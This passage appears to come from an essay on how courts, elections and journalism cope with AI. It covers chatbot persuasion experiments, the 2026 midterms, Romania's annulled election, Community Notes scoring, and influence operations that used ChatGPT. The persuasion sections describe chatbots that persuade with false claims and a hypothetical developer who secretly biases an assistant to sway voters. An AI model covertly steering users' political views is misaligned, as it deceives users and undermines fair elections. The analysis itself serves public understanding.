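The court kept pace in April, since a quick refusal is still a response. The problem came later, when the deadline for removing Claude passed 23 days before the final ruling. If Anthropic had won in September, the Department would have had to undo a removal that should already have been complete. The judges had foreseen part of this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they promised to work quickly because the company would probably "suffer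 some irreparable harm". Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

An American court considering an emergency order usually weighs four things: who is likely to win the case, whether the applicant would suffer harm that money could not repair, how the order would affect the other side, and the public interest. It must decide within days or weeks, before it has seen all the evidence, and any decision may be unfair to somebody. If the Washington court had suspended the designation and the government's fears had been justified, the order would have made it harder for the Department to remove a risk to its own systems. The judges refused, which left Anthropic to bear the harm from the designation while the case continued.

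Speeding up a case is fairer to both sides than either interim decision, because a mistaken decision then has less time to do harm. Judges can do this for a few urgent cases but not for 41,490, since moving one case forward means moving others back.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argues that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. This kind of correction makes human judges preferable to a model whose errors nobody can appeal, but here it would come at least nine months after Hegseth's designation and at least two months after the deadline for removing Claude.

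## Elections under AI persuasion

A court ruling for Anthropic next year could still end the company's exclusion from the Department's work, but elections rarely allow such a late correction. Voters choose on a fixed day, the winner usually takes office soon afterwards, and nobody can rerun the campaign fairly. If chatbots mislead the town's pensioner in the last week, the town has a few days to respond. After that, it has to accept the result until the next election or find someone with the authority to cancel the vote. How hard this makes premise 5 to defend depends partly on how many votes AI can change.

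### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies of political chatbots appeared in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election.

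*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

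| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Shift straight after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | People who had no persuasive conversation | 8.3 points with a basic instruction to persuade, 10.6 with an instruction to use facts | 36% to 42% of the effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,306 in the US, plus samples in Canada and Poland | People whose chatbot backed the other candidate | Almost 4 points among Trump supporters, up to 10 among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland | About a third of the US effect after one month |
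| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 4,055 in the studies of opinion | People who chatted with AI about a non-political topic | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

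False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checkers could therefore make these chatbots somewhat less persuasive, but the chatbots would still benefit from making many claims, since a campaign can also use carefully chosen true ones.

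The 2025 study also tested something close to Paul Christiano's imagined attacker who writes several messages and sends the most persuasive one. At each turn, a second model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of the far larger GPT-4o, but added only 0.6 points on average to the effect of leading commercial models. Small open models can run on a laptop, so an attacker could use this method without leaving a record at any AI company. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than a point, so the experiments provide little evidence that AI will win elections by tailoring messages to each voter.

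A change of opinion does not always change a vote. In Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author on both December studies, said that about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants switched their intended vote, as did about one in 25 Americans. AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. In the contest with the canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7.

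How quickly these effects fade matters for premise 5. The two British studies together suggest that a shift of 13 points might shrink to about 5 after a month and 2 after ten months, although they used different models and participants. A campaign therefore has good reason to hold its conversations in the last few days before the vote, so that the town counts the votes before most of the effect wears off. Courts and journalists also have the least time to respond then.

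### From paid participants to ordinary voters

The participants in these experiments were paid and had agreed to talk to the AI, and those in the 2025 British study had to stay for at least two exchanges. Most voters, by contrast, delete political text messages. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which leaves it unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign.

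*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and then accepting it. The experiments above mainly measure the second. The paper estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. This saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the difference in cost between an hour of canvassing and an hour of chatbot use. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) concludes that getting voters' attention is the main obstacle.

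CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, an American firm that runs chatbots for Democratic campaigns, sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterms. These led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. If the mayor's rival sent one text to each of the town's 10,000 voters, she could expect about 117 conversations at that rate. With the switching rates Rand reported, those conversations would win her between 5 and 12 votes. If the mayor would otherwise win by 5,200 votes to 4,800, her rival needs more than 200 people to switch. The estimate of 5 to 12 votes may be too high, since people who answer campaign texts may already have made up their minds.

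Large field experiments on ordinary advertising also found much smaller effects than people might expect. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million programme that showed social media advertisements to voters in five American states for eight months in 2020. Among the 2 million voters studied, it had no detectable effect on average turnout. Chatbots may do better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But that was another survey experiment, in which the researchers already had people's attention.

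The best evidence on the difference comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot for eight weeks.

- For the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
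- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which it argued openly.

Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

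This is strong evidence against the idea that an assistant could quietly reverse its users' politics within a few weeks. The effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up, or because covert argument is weak even when it does. In the first case, the effect might be larger in the last weeks of a campaign, when people ask about politics more often.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody has demonstrated a large effect outside a study. Campaigns publish how many conversations their chatbots had, but these counts don't show how those voters would otherwise have voted.

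### Chatbots that voters already use

People who consult a chatbot about an election have already given it their attention. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys that put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, depending on the question. In addition, 65% say they see AI-written summaries in search results at least sometimes.

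The Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. When ChatGPT could use its memory of a user, its answers moved slightly towards that user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. It gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for.

A Yale study found a very different figure. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that researchers let about 2,500 weekly chatbot users talk freely with chatbots, and that 36% asked for help in choosing a candidate. Once users had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The results are compatible because the Princeton users sent fixed questions that mentioned at most one or two priorities. A chatbot that declines to name a candidate at first may name one after a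 few more messages.

Such a recommendation need not be manipulative. A voter who cares most about water bills may reasonably ask which candidate has promised to cut them. But to recommend a candidate, the chatbot has to weigh a promise against a record, and the mayor and her rival would disagree about how to do that.

When voters use an AI assistant every day, its developer could also carry out an attack. Suppose 40% of the town's 10,000 voters use the same assistant, and its developer secretly gives it a bias that works as well as the covert chatbot did. If 1% of those users switch sides, that is 40 votes, which changes the margin between the candidates by 80. If only 8% of voters use the assistant, the lower estimate, 8 people switch. Neither shift would overturn the mayor's lead of 400, but the larger one would overturn a lead of less than 80 votes, and the developer wouldn't have to send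 any unwanted texts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that power may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. That would be a threat of power as well as persuasion. Audits like Princeton's can detect a consistent lean, but Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) shows that such findings can quickly go out of date. Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. About a week after the vote, none cited it, and ChatGPT named a better match for the user's priorities in 34 of 616 answers.

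### The US midterms of November 2026

Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes a video showing Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won in a Democratic landslide that the polls had largely predicted.

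KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist who thinks many of the ads were too absurd to work. One voter remembered thinking the ads were obviously fake but could not recall what any of them said. These explanations are plausible, but the candidates' defeat doesn't measure the effect of the ads, because the candidates might have lost by more without them. A landslide is also a poor test of small effects, because a one-point shift doesn't change who wins a race decided by ten points.

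US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but that their efforts appeared minimal overall. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned CNA that some operations may come to light only much later, and that their targets have little reason to say they were targeted.

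The disaster predicted for the previous general election had not happened either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Making content similar to the other half without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most, according to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025).

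Officials and companies were not especially well prepared in 2026, so the quiet result was partly due to weak attacks. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports researchers' view that election officials need more money, expertise and coordination with AI companies. In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about voting. But most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A voter who asked a chatbot whether the Talarico video was real might have received the wrong answer.

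### Romania's cancelled election

In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court had to decide whether manipulation had spoiled an election, a question no American institution had to decide about the midterms. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with 22.9% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later it cancelled the whole election, two days before the second round and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote.

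In between, President Klaus Iohannis had published intelligence documents describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, including 797 created in 2016 and left almost unused. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The documents also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems and said that Romania was a target of Russian operations, but they did not publicly prove that Russia had run the campaign. Nobody showed that the attacks had changed any votes.

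The court's ruling cited undeclared money and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the published evidence mostly concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and missing labels on political content. AI helped spread the videos in the sense that TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning, but the documents contained little evidence that chatbots or AI-made videos had won Georgescu his votes. Romania's case therefore shows more about how an institution responds to online manipulation than about persuasion by generative AI.

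The evidence also did not show how many votes the manipulation had changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. If the campaign's hidden support had won him fewer votes than that, and those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, he would have reached the second round anyway. The court did not try to calculate how many votes had changed, and relied instead on a broader judgement that the candidates had not competed on equal terms and that voters had not been able to form their opinions freely.

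The evidence included intelligence documents that compared an influencer campaign, which ended up helping Georgescu, to a Russian operation. Later in December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for that campaign. If the court had waited three weeks, it would have known this, but the country might have had a new president by then.

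Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who would have faced Georgescu in the second round, called the decision to cancel the election illegal and immoral. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, accused Romania of cancelling an election on flimsy suspicions. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, examined when courts may cancel elections, without ruling on Romania's facts. It advised that courts should do so only in exceptional circumstances, hear the parties, and not rely solely on classified intelligence, which the parties cannot properly challenge.

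The court used a great deal of power to protect the election from one possible abuse of power. Nine judges, chosen by parliament and the president, overrode more than nine million votes. Iohannis stayed in office past the end of his term in December, until he resigned in February. In March the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and the court upheld the ban. A government that wanted to stop an outsider from winning would also plan to take these steps.

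The rerun makes that reading less convincing. The governing coalition's candidate finished third in the first round on 4 May 2025, so the cancellation did not give the coalition the presidency. Two weeks later Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, beat the nationalist George Simion with 53.6% of the vote. Simion asked the court to cancel that election too, and it refused.

The court acted in time by the measure of premise 5. It ruled 12 days after the vote and before anyone took office, and the country elected a president 163 days after the ruling. But the court ruled only two days after the intelligence was published, which gave Georgescu no real opportunity to answer that intelligence. A warning during the campaign would have required much less power than cancelling the result.

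### Labels, bans and quick rulings

Disclosure rules are the mildest defence that can work before polling day. By the end of 2024, 16 American states had passed laws on AI in elections. About 30 now have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, according to KPBS. Some of these laws do not require a disclaimer, and most states do not require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI.

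A label that only identifies AI may do very little to make a message less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by AI. The arguments moved support by nearly 10 points whether the label named an AI, a human expert or no author, even though more than 90% of the people who saw a named author believed the label.

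*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested different notices with 1,500 people. One told them that they were talking to an AI, as the European Union's AI Act requires. Another also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its goal. Revealing the persuasive intent reduced persuasion. But a campaign might keep its intent out of such a notice by omitting the order to persuade from the chatbot's instructions. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI with no instruction to persuade, which simply supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one instructed to persuade.

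Software could confirm that a notice matches the instructions a campaign has given its chatbot, so this rule fits the half of the strategy that assigns checkable tasks to AI. Campaigns may resist it because disclosure could count against them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and the UK judged hypothetical messages from campaigns and penalised both the use of AI and the attempt to persuade. Honest campaigns would face this penalty, while foreign operations would leave out the notice. Teaching voters what to expect would not depend on the attacker's cooperation, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that even a short lesson helps.

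Some governments ban deceptive AI content near polling day. Texas made certain deepfakes a crime in the last 30 days before an election, and South Korea bans deepfake campaign material for 90 days. These rules cover the period when persuasion has the largest effect and there is the least time to reply. But they either ban satire and harmless uses too or require someone to decide what is deceptive. California's law covered 120 days, and a federal judge struck it down in 2025 for violating freedom of speech.

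Rules for the final days of a campaign can also make a lie harder to correct. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread online in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovak law restricts campaigning and news coverage in the two days before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut publicly.

Corrections can work if they reach people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used AI to strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect. Instructing the models to state only accurate information also made them much less effective at promoting the theories. But participants had to read the correction as part of the study, whereas the town's pensioner may delete the election office's text as quickly as a campaign's.

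Regulators seldom act in time for the election in which a new trick first appears. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) recounts that the Federal Communications Commission responded by banning AI-generated voices in robocalls. The ban took 18 days, which is quick for a regulator, and came 16 days after the primary but nine months before the general election. The commission later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

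France has a faster procedure. Under a 2018 law, a judge can order the removal of false claims in the three months before a national election if they are being spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The judge must rule within 48 hours. In the first case, in 2019, two opposition politicians asked for the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused, partly because the minister had exaggerated a real event instead of inventing one. The law is narrow, which allowed the court to meet the deadline but also means the law would not cover the bot that tells the pensioner only selected truths.

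In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants can warn the public during a campaign if it decides that interference threatens a free and fair election. The panel issued no warning in the 2019 or 2021 elections. Its caution is understandable, because a government warning about one side's supporters can change votes. A high threshold reduces this risk but leaves smaller operations without an official response.

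### Waiting for the next election

If these defences fail, voters can still remove the winner later. If the chatbots help the rival become mayor, most of their effect on opinion will have faded within a year, and residents can judge her record at the next election. A court ruling six months after the vote comes too late to affect it, but gives people evidence to use in the next one. Slow institutions are therefore more useful against persuasion threats than they seem when judged only by whether they can act before polling day.

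The remedy has limits even when the next election is fair. During a four-year term, the new mayor could sell the water utility on a contract that her successor cannot cancel. She could also run the same chatbots again, with better models and the advantages of office. Residents will punish her for the first campaign only if somebody finds out what happened and residents believe it.

Waiting may be the worst response to a power threat. If the mayor uses her first year to replace the election office's staff and her second to fill the court, residents may have no fair way to remove her at the next election. Someone would then have needed to stop her in the first year, when each appointment was lawful and many residents still thought she had won fairly.

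## Journalism and fact-checking under AI-generated falsehood

If a new mayor spends her first year filling the election office with allies, a court can't act until someone brings a case, and voters can't react until they hear about it. Both usually depend on a reporter who reads the appointment notices and asks who the new people are.

Investigating hidden power in this way is one of journalism's three defensive jobs. Another is checking claims, such as a message that the town's water is poisoned. The third is giving residents common facts, so that they can argue about whether to sell the water utility without first arguing about whether it loses money. Speed matters most for checking claims, because a false message can do its damage in an evening. Investigations can take longer, but somebody has to pay the reporters. Common facts depend mainly on trust, since an accurate story doesn't help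 people who refuse to believe it.

### How long a correction takes

Professional fact-checkers have to notice a claim, find the evidence and publish a verdict, and readers then have to share it. In *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) tracked links on Twitter and found that people typically shared fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after the false stories. That figure is a decade old, and AI can now speed up both the research for fact-checks and the writing of false stories.

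Community Notes takes about as long. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) studied notes from January 2023 to May 2025. The median time from a post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the mean was 65.7 hours because some posts waited many days. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. If someone posts a lie about the mayor at 8 p.m. the night before the vote, a note with the median delay appears after 11 the next morning, when many residents have already voted.

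Community Notes usually appear after most of a post's audience has seen it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, puts the average delay at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of the people who will see it. Suppose a false post would reach 10,000 people without a note, and the note appears after 8,000 have seen it. Even if the note halves the remaining views, it prevents only 1,000, or 10% of the total. It would have prevented 2,500 if it had appeared after 5,000 people had seen the post, but only 13.5% of helpful notes appear that early.

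Raters are also not keeping up with the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures mean that the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03), even though people wrote many more notes, some of them with AI.

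*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) finds that other users correct misleading posts in the replies before a Community Note exists, although a reader has little reason to believe one stranger over another. A finished note can also speed up later corrections. *Community Notes Across Platforms* identified posts on Bluesky, a rival network, that repeated claims after X users had already agreed on a note, so Bluesky could have shown readers the correction immediately.

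### A rule that needs no authority on truth

Community Notes deserves a closer look because no editor or official decides which notes appear. The procedure has five steps:

1. A user writes a note about a post, and the note starts with the status "needs more ratings".
2. At least five other users rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. Software estimates each rater's position from how that person has rated other notes. It doesn't ask about anyone's politics.
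4. The software works out how much of the note's support comes from raters who share a position, and sets that part aside.
5. If the support that remains is high enough, the note appears under the post. The status can change for two weeks and then locks.

The fourth step uses a simple model of each rating:

Predicted rating = μ + b + h + (p × q)

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, b is how generous this rater usually is, p is the rater's position, and q is how far the note appeals to one side. The remainder, h, is the note's helpfulness score. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that keeps a score near zero until enough ratings support a higher one. X's published threshold for showing a note is an h of about 0.4.

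Suppose the mayor's supporters have position +1, her rival's have −1, μ is 0.3, and b is zero for everybody. Ignoring the penalty, three notes might score as follows:

| Note | Average rating from the mayor's side | Average rating from the rival's side | h | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A state regulator ordered the rise in water bills" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| "The rise was good value for residents" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
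| "The mayor ignored an engineer's safety warnings" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |

The score is what a rater halfway between the camps would give, minus the usual level, so a majority cannot simply outvote the other side. If 90% of the raters supported the mayor, the note about good value would have the highest plain average of the three, at 0.92, and the software would still hide it.

X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can recalculate every score. The town therefore has a rule about contested speech that a machine can apply and rival parties might accept, which premise 3 seemed to rule out. But the rule measures agreement between camps, and they can agree on a false note or disagree about a true one. The third note is true, and the retired engineer has the documents to prove it, but it stays hidden because the mayor's supporters rate it as unhelpful. A thousand more ratings in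 the same proportions would not change that.

Only 11.5% of the notes that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined reached agreement on publication, and 87.9% of the health notes in *Beyond the Crowd* never left "needs more ratings" status. Some of the unpublished notes were bad or seen by few people, so these figures overstate how much disagreement alone is to blame. Still, when a post had more than one note, the writers disagreed in 69% of cases about whether the post was misleading. An attacker can exploit this by choosing lies that one camp badly wants to believe, or by organising enough raters to vote a correction down.

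A newspaper, by contrast, can print the engineer's warnings without the approval of the mayor's supporters, though those supporters may not believe them.

### What a correction changes

The experiments mostly show that corrections can change people's minds, though many people suspect otherwise, so the delays matter. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among those who trusted fact-checkers least. However, as in Costello and colleagues' experiment, the participants were certain to see the correction.

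The suspicion is better founded about votes. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. The fact-checks made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but didn't change their opinion of him. The town's pensioner might similarly accept that a regulator raised her bills and still vote against the mayor. She may have other good reasons for her vote, so an unchanged vote doesn't prove that the correction failed.

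Corrections also seem to do little to stop people from posting more falsehoods. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users on X after one of their posts first received a note, and found no detectable drop in their later misleading posts. Notes rated more helpful had no clearer effect on how much the corrected users posted. Earlier studies found that corrected users post less overall and sometimes retract the corrected post. Even so, the town can't rely on notes to deter a persistent liar, so somebody has to answer each new claim.

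### Seven journalists who did not exist

Checking claims also fails when the claims are true, or are opinions, and the lie is about who is making them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two such campaigns.

The campaign from Iran invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, starting in July 2025. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) explains that the operators gave ChatGPT a draft and an outlet's submission guidelines, approved its suggested changes, and asked it for an email to the editor. Some of the invented writers had biographies and social media profiles, so an editor who searched for their names would find what looked like a career. Most of the articles criticised American policy in the war with Iran, and an honest writer could have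 made many of the same arguments.

One column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through an organisation that had supplied it with opinion pieces for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and didn't check who had written it. Middle East Monitor, a London-based site with nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers and later removed them.

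Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the Russian campaign built a research institute, the Social Research Center, which hired and paid people in Latin America and published more than 60 articles. The staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of their research was genuine. The center's supposed head, Mia Clark, was a persona made with AI.

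The same operators also spread forgeries. In Peru they posed as an education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school did so. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested denying entry to people who professed support for Bandera (WXXI News, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Because the event reportedly took place, checking whether it had happened would not have exposed the forgery.

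The forgery in Bolivia resembled the fake notice about poisoned water in the town. During protests in May 2026, the operators circulated a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off La Paz's water. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* reports that the government issued a denial. Officials and fact-checkers could rebut this kind of claim without knowing who made the recording.

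### What reach was observed, and who noticed

OpenAI rated the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message spreads, from one to six. The Russian campaign scored five because politicians had responded to it. The Iranian articles scored four because they had reached established outlets, while the Iranian operators' social media comments scored two. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, these comments typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of views, likes and replies, many from the operation's own accounts.

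A high score shows where a message went but not how many people believed it. The operators' own reports are no better evidence, since the Russians asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for. This sort of boasting has misled OpenAI before. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers an earlier Russian campaign, and outside researchers showed that the company's first estimate of that campaign's reach had relied on partnerships that were probably fictional.

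About 15 months passed between the first Iranian article and OpenAI's report. Meta had removed one invented writer's Instagram account in August 2026, but no newsroom exposed the network. OpenAI could see it because the operators had typed their plans into ChatGPT. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. More careful operators could run a model on their own computers, and the public would then have to rely on editors.

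Editors have caught similar impostors when the stories contained facts to check. "Margaux Blanchard", an invented freelancer, was first published in April 2025 and placed articles in at least six publications, including Wired and Business Insider. In August the editor Jacob Furedi received a pitch about a secret training site in Colorado, asked how she had found it, and discovered that it didn't exist. Business Insider removed its two articles within hours of hearing from the trade publication Press Gazette, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes another case, in which the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious when a columnist's invoice carried a different name. An opinion writer who invents no facts and asks for no money avoids both checks.

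A phone call would sometimes be enough to expose a false affiliation. In August 2026 OpenAI linked a Russian operation to the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at least three of the council's current and former experts were listed as affiliates of the institute, and none of them had heard of it. The check takes a few minutes for each contributor, but a weekly newspaper with one editor may not have even that much time.

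### Reporters per resident

*Local Journalist Index* (Muck Rack and Rebuild Local News, 2025) estimates that the number of local journalists per 100,000 people in the United States fell from about 40 in 2002 to 8.2 in 2025. More than 1,000 counties had less than one full-time equivalent. At the 2025 average, a town with 10,000 voters has roughly one journalist, who can study the mayor's appointments or answer the day's false claims but will struggle to do both.

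AI can help that journalist search documents, but it also makes journalists cheaper for an owner to replace. Futurism found in September 2026 that a company called Brown Brothers Media had bought several websites, laid off dozens of writers and published large numbers of AI-generated articles, many under invented names. The company told Futurism it had stopped using those names in May.

Some reporters have nonetheless uncovered important uses of AI that the public didn't know about.

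| What reporters exposed | Time from the event to publication | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas sheriff's office searched a national network of AI number-plate cameras for a woman who had had an abortion (404 Media, May 2025) | 20 days | Illinois examined outside searches of its cameras, and the company running the network restricted them |
| An Israeli intelligence unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers (The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, August 2025) | About three years | Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services 50 days later |
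| False intelligence prepared with AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship (CNN, September 2026) | Several months | The boarding had already not gone ahead |

The third case comes from Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, which mentions CNN's investigation. TRT Haber's *OpenAI* dates the incident to the spring. CNN's report came too late to affect the decision about the ship, but early enough for voters and legislators to ask how the military checks such intelligence before it acts on the next report.

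Whether journalism kept pace in the second case depends on whose harm is counted. Publication came years too late for people whose calls the unit had already recorded, but it then quickly limited what the unit could do with Microsoft's services. The table also overstates how well journalism performs, because it leaves out every abuse that reporters have not yet found.

Speed depended more on access than on how fast the reporters worked. The Texas story came from search logs that police forces released under public-records laws, and the logs gave the reason for each search. The Microsoft story needed leaked documents and insiders willing to talk. Both kinds of access could shrink. Governments swamped by AI-written requests for information may impose fees or limits that also apply to reporters, and an agency that replaces its clerks with AI has fewer people who might call a newspaper.

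### Facts that opponents both accept

Gallup found in September 2025 that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. That was the lowest figure it had recorded, and it included 51% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), which used a different question in 48 countries, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time. That figure had been stable for three years, so the decline in trust is partly specific to the United States.

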